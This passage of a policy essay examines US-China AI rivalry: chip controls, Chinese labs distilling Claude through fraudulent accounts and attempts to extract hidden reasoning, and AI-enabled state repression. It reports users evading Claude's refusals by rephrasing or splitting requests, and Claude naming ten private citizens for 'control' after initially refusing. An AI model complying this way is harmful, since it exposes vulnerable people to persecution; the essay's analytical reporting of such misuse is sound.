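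Anthropic replies that Beijing set out to build its own chip industry years before the controls, with programmes such as Made in China 2025. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. IFP adds that Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, so they will sell whatever they produce, and American chips would add to China's total without displacing Chinese ones. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for Huawei by ordering companies to buy Huawei's chips. The government's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would do so, which makes it less likely that exports could keep China dependent on Nvidia.

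The reply is less convincing on software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because the best AI labs have spent years finding their faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei, since the controls push them onto its chips. Huawei is still far behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines that claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them.

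How much this should worry Washington depends on when advanced AI arrives. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, even with the extra practice. If transformative AI exists in 2028, as Anthropic expects, the controls will have had most of their effect before China's chip industry is strong enough to offset them. If Ding is right that the effects on national power will take ten years or more, the United States could spend much of that time competing with a chip industry that its controls helped to build.

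## Whether Chinese labs depend on copying American models

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than America's advantage in chips would suggest. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs make up much of the difference by distilling American models. If Chhabra's estimates from July are right, copying has halved the lead American companies could have had. Several researchers outside Anthropic think copying matters much less, mainly because of the way labs now train their best models.

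### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token that could come next. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 7%. In the original form of distillation, a weaker "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher gives token i the probability tᵢ and the student gives it sᵢ, training adjusts the student to reduce

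L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than the answer "Canberra" alone, because the student also learns the probability the teacher gave each alternative.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) credits Google researchers with developing distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Helen Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and is a former OpenAI board member. She notes that Google makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. A competitor can't use exactly the same method, because the paid services don't reveal the output probabilities it requires.

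A competitor can still train on the teacher model's written answers. It sends the teacher many questions, throws away the poor replies and trains its own model to predict the good ones. The most useful replies include the reasoning that led to the answer. American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning, so some competitors try to get the teacher to reveal it or write a substitute.

A lab can also use the stronger model as a grader. The model being trained answers a question, the stronger model scores the answer against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

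Each of these helps with only part of the work of building a model:

| Stage | What the lab does | What a rival's model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict trillions of words of text | Some extra text, but little of the total and none of the computing |
| Mid-training and fine-tuning | Trains the model on worked examples and good answers | Much of the data |
| Reinforcement learning | Has the model attempt tasks and reinforces what succeeded | Tasks and sometimes grades, but not the attempts |

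Reinforcement learning has become more important since labs began building reasoning models. It works best when a model learns from its own attempts, because a stronger model's solution may contain steps the weaker model would never have taken. Producing those attempts uses most of the computing in reinforcement learning, so a lab needs its own chips no matter how many answers it has collected from Claude.

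Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning. In Beren's view, distilled data mainly helps a model solve enough problems at the start for reinforcement learning to work. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a lab could skip this step, though training was less efficient and the results slightly odd. That experiment may still have relied partly on American data, since US agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled American models to train V3, on which it built R1.

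### What Anthropic reported in February

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges:

| Lab | Exchanges | Share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | about four-fifths | Programming by AI agents, use of software tools |
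| Moonshot | 3.4 million | about one-fifth | Agents' reasoning, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | under 1% | Reasoning, grading, replies that satisfy Chinese censors |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says that the labs bought access from resellers, which spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

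Outsiders cannot check the attribution, but OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns, and Toner considers the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong.

The split of exchanges between the labs doesn't fit well with the view that distillation explains Chinese progress. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax had almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek. If copying Claude were the main source of a lab's strength, MiniMax should have been well ahead, but in May CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

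Several explanations for this are consistent with Anthropic's view. DeepSeek may have distilled other companies' models more heavily than Anthropic's, as OpenAI has long alleged. It may also have hidden its activity better. A reader of Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, suggested that 150,000 was only the number Anthropic could attribute with confidence.

The number of exchanges is also a crude measure. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert wrote that 150,000 samples would have a "negligible" effect on DeepSeek's next model. But he later put a typical fine-tuning dataset at around a million prompts, so 150,000 carefully chosen ones could be a noticeable part of it. For MiniMax and Moonshot together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning dataset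 for his own team's Olmo 3 model. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model if the labs worked out how to use it, since a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse.

### How much distillation contributes

The US government gives the highest estimates of this dependence. In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. They asserted that it makes developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

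A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor, though she thought its importance was unclear from the public evidence. Kyle Chan, testifying to the House that month, pointed to Chinese research papers whose innovations American researchers recognise.

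Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that the practice is widespread and that some researchers describe it openly. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a lab pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it in training. In official documents, Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

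An earlier Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that Chinese military researchers were also training specialised systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a cyberwarfare unit of the People's Liberation Army used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. These reports support Anthropic's claim that American models help China's military. But many of the examples involve small models trained on the outputs of older American ones, so they are weak evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek stays close to the frontier.

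In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is losing importance as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models, which anyone can download, are now good enough to distil. A Chinese lab that lost access to Claude could therefore distil another Chinese lab's model. Lambert thinks American models help most when a lab enters a field where those models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Training on their answers gives the lab's model its first successes, but most of the work still remains.

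Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks Chinese labs want data from Claude. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for examples written and checked by human experts. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese labs and found no comparable industry. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and dropped them because the quality was poor. Beren thinks China has plenty of experts who could do this work, but that distilling a model is much cheaper than paying them. Both expect China to manage without American data if it has to, and Xu calls losing it a "temporary setback".

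Neither of them estimates how long the setback would last, which matters a great deal for Anthropic's argument. Chinese labs might take a year to build up a supply of expert data. That delay would matter little in a contest lasting decades, but if transformative AI arrives in 2028, it would be most of what Anthropic is asking for.

Xu also argued that only independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot badly needed distillation, because labs inside large companies have their own data. The September advisory weakens this distinction by accusing Alibaba of using distillation on an industrial scale to improve Qwen, though Alibaba may still need it less than Moonshot does.

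He suggests that the United States might benefit from letting some distillation continue, because labs that rely on it may never learn to take the lead. The Shanghai researchers gave a similar warning about their own project, writing that too much distillation could stifle original work. His suggestion resembles Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips to China, and both are weaker if the next two years matter most.

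Chhabra's estimate that distillation is worth six to nine months looks too high for DeepSeek, if Anthropic's figures are nearly complete. It is more plausible for a lab that started late in a field where Claude was strong, such as programming with agents. Anthropic has not published the reasoning behind the estimate. The best test would be to train the same model with and without outputs from American models.

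### The accusation over Claude Fable

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. He said the company had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand and built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios gave no evidence, as Alberto Romero pointed out. Helberg, the under secretary of state, called the affair "a heist", according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

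Fable is unlikely to have played a large role. Because of the government's June order, customers had access to the model for only about 19 days before K3 came out: three in early June and the rest after Fable returned on 30 June. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS".

Xian's joke leaves out the three days in June, and Kratsios had not claimed that Moonshot trained the whole model on Fable. A lab can add distilled data near the end of training, and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude within a day shows how quickly collection can start. But Moonshot would also have had to filter the answers, train on them and test the result. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, though its answers could help later models. Romero asks why Moonshot did not wait a few more weeks to release K3 if it was getting so much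 from Fable.

Romero considers three explanations:

- Moonshot used Fable briefly in the last stage of training. He doubts that it had time to gain much.
- Moonshot distilled older Claude models, and officials confused them with Fable. He thinks this is much more likely.
- Moonshot got into Mythos, the model from which Anthropic made Fable, through one of the partners in Project Glasswing. He finds this improbable, partly because the White House named Fable.

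The explanation about older models has the best support, because Anthropic had already linked Moonshot in the February report to 3.4 million exchanges with them. The White House might still have good evidence that Moonshot collected Fable's answers in July. That would confirm the misconduct, but it wouldn't show that Fable's answers made K3 a strong model.

Some people dismissed the accusation because K3 beat Fable on several benchmarks, and they assumed that a model could not surpass the one it was distilled from. Lambert's counterexample is Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus. He attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Opus well.

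The agencies accused Moonshot of distillation again in September. Their summary links DeepSeek's campaigns to R1 and V3 and Alibaba's to Qwen, but it doesn't mention any Moonshot model. Kratsios's assertion is still the main evidence for the claim about Fable and K3.

### Whether distillation is theft

Kratsios and Bessent both describe large-scale distillation as stealing. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds that most American laws against taking intellectual property fit it poorly.

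Copyright does little to prevent distillation, which copies a model's answers. It could protect the model's software code, but American law protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. Patents don't help much either, because a distiller can imitate what a model does without using a patented method, and the labs have not claimed otherwise.

Trade secret law requires the owner to have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but any customer can get answers from Claude. Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim over distillation would very probably fail. To see how far the law reaches, he examines *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a company pursue a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes from its website. However, those quotes came from a proprietary database, and the company also alleged that the defendants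 had copied its code. Toner is more open to a claim over distillation, and suggests that recreating a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if the distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but says there is no evidence that they did. Anthropic had reported in February that Moonshot tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's reasoning, and Lambert says labs get useful data by making American services reveal reasoning they are supposed to hide. A court would have to decide whether a lab had obtained the original reasoning or only an account the model wrote afterwards. DeepSeek, for instance, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer Claude had already completed.

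Distillation can break a contract, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. But breaking a website's terms is usually not a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, when he looked up a licence plate for money in a database he was allowed to use. Under that ruling, the law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not those who misuse information they are entitled to see.

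The fraudulent accounts are a more promising basis for a case. A customer who returns under a false name after Anthropic cuts them off has arguably got past a barrier rather than just broken a rule. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions, under the same Act, of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to obtain protected records. He therefore wants the government to pursue those who gain access by deception rather than create a new property right in model outputs.

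Lambert objects to the word "attack" for a similar reason. He argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that it will make people associate a standard research technique with crime, and he would call what the Chinese labs did "jailbreaking or abuse". Anthropic says that distillation is widely used and legitimate, so the two sides disagree more about the name than the technique. The name could matter if lawmakers wrote it into a statute that also covered university researchers.

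Critics of the labs answer the charge of theft more bluntly, by pointing out that American companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its pirated books, and a judge approved the settlement in July. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is among those who have noted the irony.

China's commerce ministry accuses Washington of a double standard. It said in July that many American firms had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Lambert confirms that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones.

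The best reply to the ministry is that Chinese labs released those models for others to use, so Nvidia did not need thousands of false accounts to get access, while Anthropic had barred the Chinese labs from Claude. But American companies have also done what their competitors forbid. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered "Partly". Lambert says AI companies have hardly ever enforced their terms against distillation, and he knew of only one prominent case before the recent ones involving Chinese labs.

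The comparison with pirated books weakens Anthropic's standing to complain more than it weakens the policy argument. If distillation undermines the chip controls, it does so regardless of how Anthropic treated authors. The comparison works better as an argument against giving AI companies new rights over their models' answers. As Sokhansanj points out, these companies trained their models on everyone else's work, and such rights would let them stop others from training on those answers.

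### The government's response

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) on 22 April. The bill would put foreign distillers on a public list and allow sanctions against them. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports two objections from experts. They say the bill's definition relies too much on breaches of companies' terms of service, which vary and can change at any time, and that the government could list a company based on an AI lab's accusation without independent evidence. They would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and require a published summary of the evidence in each case.

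The full House had still not passed the bill by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder measure that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on preventing distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

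Kratsios issued the White House memorandum, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, on 23 April. It said the administration would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It also called legitimate distillation an essential part of the industry. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that the State Department told its embassies to raise the issue with other governments, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

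American officials took the complaint to Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

The joint advisory followed on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It is mainly meant to help American companies recognise and block distillation campaigns. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies over distillation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

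By 20 November the administration had not carried out Bessent's July threat of sanctions. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment than as a way to stop the practice. Lambert thinks fully preventing it is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models.

A company can make distillation much harder by not selling a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can also screen customers more strictly, but Toner warns that this will block some legitimate ones.

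## Whether advanced AI would automate repression

Anthropic wants to keep American chips and models from Chinese labs largely because of what it thinks the CCP would do with better AI. The central warning of the 2028 paper is that a government with powerful AI could repress its people without needing many of them to help. The argument has four steps:

1. An autocrat needs many people to watch the population, judge who is a threat and punish them.
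2. Those people can refuse, desert or change sides, which limits what the autocrat can ask of them.
3. Powerful AI could do the same work and would not refuse.
4. An autocrat with such AI would no longer face that limit.

Anthropic is cautious about the third step, saying that powerful AI "may remove" the dependence on human enforcers. The argument comes from Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Platformer quotes this line in *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*.

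### Why enforcers matter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes two ways police and soldiers restrain a government. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also use their own judgement and refuse an order, either as a whole force or individually. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he fled the capital the same day.

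This check often fails. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared the streets in June. A government can usually replace one person who refuses, so the check works only when many people refuse at about the same time. AI could therefore weaken the check long before it replaced every enforcer. A ruler who needed ten thousand enforcers instead of a million could choose the most loyal and pay them well.

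*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that such states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which an AI agent can only simulate, and that an agent without feelings would not fear punishment for working against the regime. But such an agent would also feel no pity for the people it was told to repress. Whether it obeys depends mostly on its training, and a government can demand a model trained to obey. Training is still unreliable, which might make a ruler hesitate to arm such a system. The government would also depend on the engineers who ran the system, though they would be far fewer than the police and soldiers it replaced.

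### How much of the work AI already does

The most detailed recent evidence is in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Its surveillance cases, from January to July, include people working for or in line with the governments of China, Iran and Mali. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, can see only what happens on its own service, and has a political interest in the conclusion. Some of its attributions are tentative. But the report is more believable because it embarrasses the company by showing that Claude did much of the surveillance work.

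Governments already collect data automatically, with cameras, phone taps and software that copies social media posts. AI has made such systems easier to build. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks for the state intelligence service. It can recognise a speaker's voice even after they change SIM cards. The consultant also removed the warrant requirement from the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number.

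Anthropic's main example in the 2028 paper is Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. Anthropic says this enabled repression on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. But the authorities also used very large numbers of police, camp guards and officials who stayed in Uyghur families' homes. The technology let enforcers reach more people, but the CCP still needed enforcers and was able to find them.

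Language models have had their biggest effect on the reading of collected data. According to the September report, a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One operator had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members, with notes on anything officials could use to pressure them. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Another user, who spoke no Arabic, spent several days trying to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria, while Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies.

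AI has also begun to suggest whom to target. One Chinese user, apparently a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for "control". Such control could mean intercepting people on their way to petition the government, summoning them for coercive questioning, or watching their movements.

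AI would choose targets entirely by itself only if officials acted on its suggestions without checking them, and its errors would then matter more. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand in China would flag 1.4 million innocent people. A dictatorship can tolerate more injustice than a court can, but people have less reason to obey if they might be punished anyway.

Punishment is the part of repression where AI does the least. Software can impose some penalties by itself, such as blocking a bank account or the purchase of a train ticket. In testimony on Chinese surveillance, CNAS (2023) quotes Xi's aim for the social credit system to leave the untrustworthy "unable to move a single step". But in the Chinese cases Anthropic describes, a person would still have had to follow, question or arrest the target.

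A government that wanted to replace police officers and prison guards would need armed machines that could work among civilians without an operator. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei lists fully autonomous weapons as one of four tools of repression, along with mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises rulers on strategy. Even in the war in Ukraine, most drones still have human pilots, so the part of the argument about autonomous weapons is the furthest from being true.

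AI models sometimes refuse, as human officials do. Claude declined to help with covert interrogation in the operation against Uyghurs in Syria, and it turned down nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user. Platformer reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister.

Determined users got around Claude's refusals by rephrasing their requests or splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. A model normally has no memory of refusals from the previous session. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users moved to open-source models when Claude's safeguards became too much trouble. The Malian service runs its platform on local models, so it kept the system after Anthropic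 banned the consultant.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

AI could also reduce the need for enforcers by stopping protests before they start. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues looked for this effect in China. They collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news coverage between 2014 and 2020, and compared them with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

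They found that local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because the places with the most AI are often the ones most prone to protest. The economists got round the problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. They tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less of it where the police had already bought a lot of AI. In their main estimate, the effect of such weather on unrest was

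effect = 0.92 − 0.23A

where A is the local stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. In a place one standard deviation above average, the same weather therefore produced about a quarter less additional unrest. Where the police had large stocks of both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

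The estimate is not very precise. In its basic form it is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level once the economists account for differences in population. They left out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of the contracts in Xinjiang. Their data also end before police could have used today's language models. They do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

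The finding most relevant to the enforcer argument is that a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. AI seems to have replaced some patrol officers, but the state still needed people it could trust to act on the results.

Repression also helped the industry grow. Two years after winning a police contract that followed local unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for private customers. They became three times as likely to start exporting.

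### Whether repression would spread from China

Anthropic warns that a CCP lead in AI could strengthen repression around the world, partly because China already sells surveillance technology to other autocrats. At least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology by 2023, according to CNAS. In ChinAI, Ding shares the concern about surveillance but says it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched global repression. He compares Anthropic's view to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic.

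Ding draws on Mueller and Yoo's *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (2023), a study of China's growing role in setting technical standards for the internet. Mueller and Yoo point out that the existing internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They argue that an internet built on Chinese lines should likewise not make a government more repressive unless that government has already embraced authoritarianism. They also warn against assuming that China intends its standards to spread repression.

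Surveillance systems are more direct tools of repression than internet standards, and the evidence on their export is less reassuring. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. The data cover 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones, according to *China is exporting its AI surveillance state*.

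In an earlier version of the study, Beraja and colleagues found no such tilt towards autocracies in AI from the United States, or in other advanced technologies from China. The pattern is therefore not just a result of China trading more with autocracies in general. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this does not show that the technology caused the decline. A government planning a crackdown might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

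The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Mueller and Yoo's argument is about governments that have not embraced authoritarianism, and many of the buyers had already embraced it. Surveillance AI probably helps existing autocrats stay in power, as it seems to have done in China, but nobody has shown that it turns a stable democracy into a dictatorship. Weak democracies are the hardest to judge, because a leader tempted to crack down may do so only if the tools are available.

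It is less clear that any of this depends on China having the best AI. China became the main exporter of surveillance AI while American companies led in AI overall, and some governments have since used American models. The consultant in Mali subscribed to Claude. S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, seems to have been behind a platform that used Claude to profile people in Iran and the Gulf, until Anthropic banned the account in June. An open-weight model, Chinese or American, could have been used without an account that anyone could ban. A government used to need a specialist company to build such systems, but now one programmer with a subscription can do much of the work.

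### Whether a longer lead would prevent it

A government can repress its own people with AI that is good enough, even if another country has something better. All the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos. Klein told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments targeted. Chinese labs are only about five to nine months behind, so Beijing probably has its own models that can do most of this work.

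A rough calculation suggests that the Chinese state could also afford to have AI read nearly everything its citizens write. If each of China's 1.4 billion people writes 3,000 tokens a day, or a little over 2,000 English words, the total is 4.2 trillion tokens. At $0.14 per million, the price of input to DeepSeek's V4 Flash, reading it all once would cost about $590,000 a day, or $215 million a year. This would add only about 3% to the tokens that China was already processing each day. The model's replies would cost extra, and analysing speech and video would cost much more. Even so, a shortage of advanced chips probably would not stop the state from reading its citizens' messages.

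Chip controls and a longer lead could do more to delay uses that need better AI or far more compute, such as tracking everyone on live video or replacing police with machines. Anthropic also expects AI from democracies to make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights. Amodei would go further and use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder. A lead might help, for example by giving people better tools to evade censorship, but Beijing would still control the networks they had to use.

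*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls it strange that Amodei cites Chinese repression as a reason to help build American weapons, since he concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from that repression. The criticism is fair for repression inside China, because American weapons would do little to protect people there. An American lead in AI is more useful to people outside China, because it would make it harder for the CCP to coerce them.

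### The same tools in democracies

An elected government could also use AI to get round officials who might refuse an order. Amodei wrote in an essay, according to The Decoder, that democracies may use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Within about a month of the essay, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over which uses to rule out.

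Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to work on its classified networks. It refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a Friday deadline to accept "all lawful use". If he refused, the Pentagon might force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies tied to hostile governments. Anthropic still refused. On 27 February the administration applied the label and banned the company from government contracts, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

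The Pentagon argued that it was responsible for using the technology legally, and officials denied that the dispute was about surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's terms to a rule against using a particular aircraft for a particular mission. The objection is reasonable, since nobody elected Anthropic. But Platformer answers that there are almost no federal laws on military AI, so "all lawful use" would allow nearly anything. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that even the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans" is harder to define than it seems.

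The Pentagon reportedly wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *The age of spying*). Experts warn that AI, combined with the administration's large collections of personal data, threatens privacy in new ways (Nazzaro, 2026, *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*).

In October 2025, three labour unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over AI tools that allegedly searched visa holders' and permanent residents' social media posts for hostile opinions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions, said the government could not do this on such a scale with human reviewers alone. Anthropic makes much the same point about Xinjiang, though the consequences for the people under surveillance are very different.

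Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision in court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

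Anthropic could publicly refuse its government and then sue it, which a Chinese lab could hardly do. But Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from obtaining AI. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* raises the question of whether Google and OpenAI are prepared to enable mass state surveillance. A government that relies on AI instead of soldiers needs only one of a few companies to agree, and no longer has to worry about thousands of people refusing.

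Those companies would also have considerable power. The Decoder reports that Amodei worries autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". Having only a handful of AI companies raises a similar problem. Anthropic uncovered the Chinese and Iranian operations by examining what people did with Claude. A less scrupulous company could use the same ability to watch its critics, and a government could demand access to what the company found.

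The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was hiring an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to track threats that included terrorism, crime and activism. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* treats this as surveillance of dissent, but the job advertisement is weak evidence of that because large companies have ordinary reasons to employ security staff. A legal expert in the same article raises the more convincing concern that AI companies will feel pressure to report too many people to the police as the companies become more hated.

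Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar quoted in Platformer, thinks the Pentagon would never have threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Congress had set rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such rules could bind the government no matter which company it bought from, so the limits would not depend on a supplier being willing to refuse.

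## Whether a large American lead makes AI safer

Anthropic also wants a longer lead because it thinks a close contest is bad for safety. It argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind them, companies in both countries are likely to feel more pressure to skip safety testing, and governments could become reluctant to regulate. It does not estimate the size of either effect. In its favourable scenario, a lead of 12 to 24 months gives democracies "critical breathing room" to write the rules.

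### A mathematical model of the race

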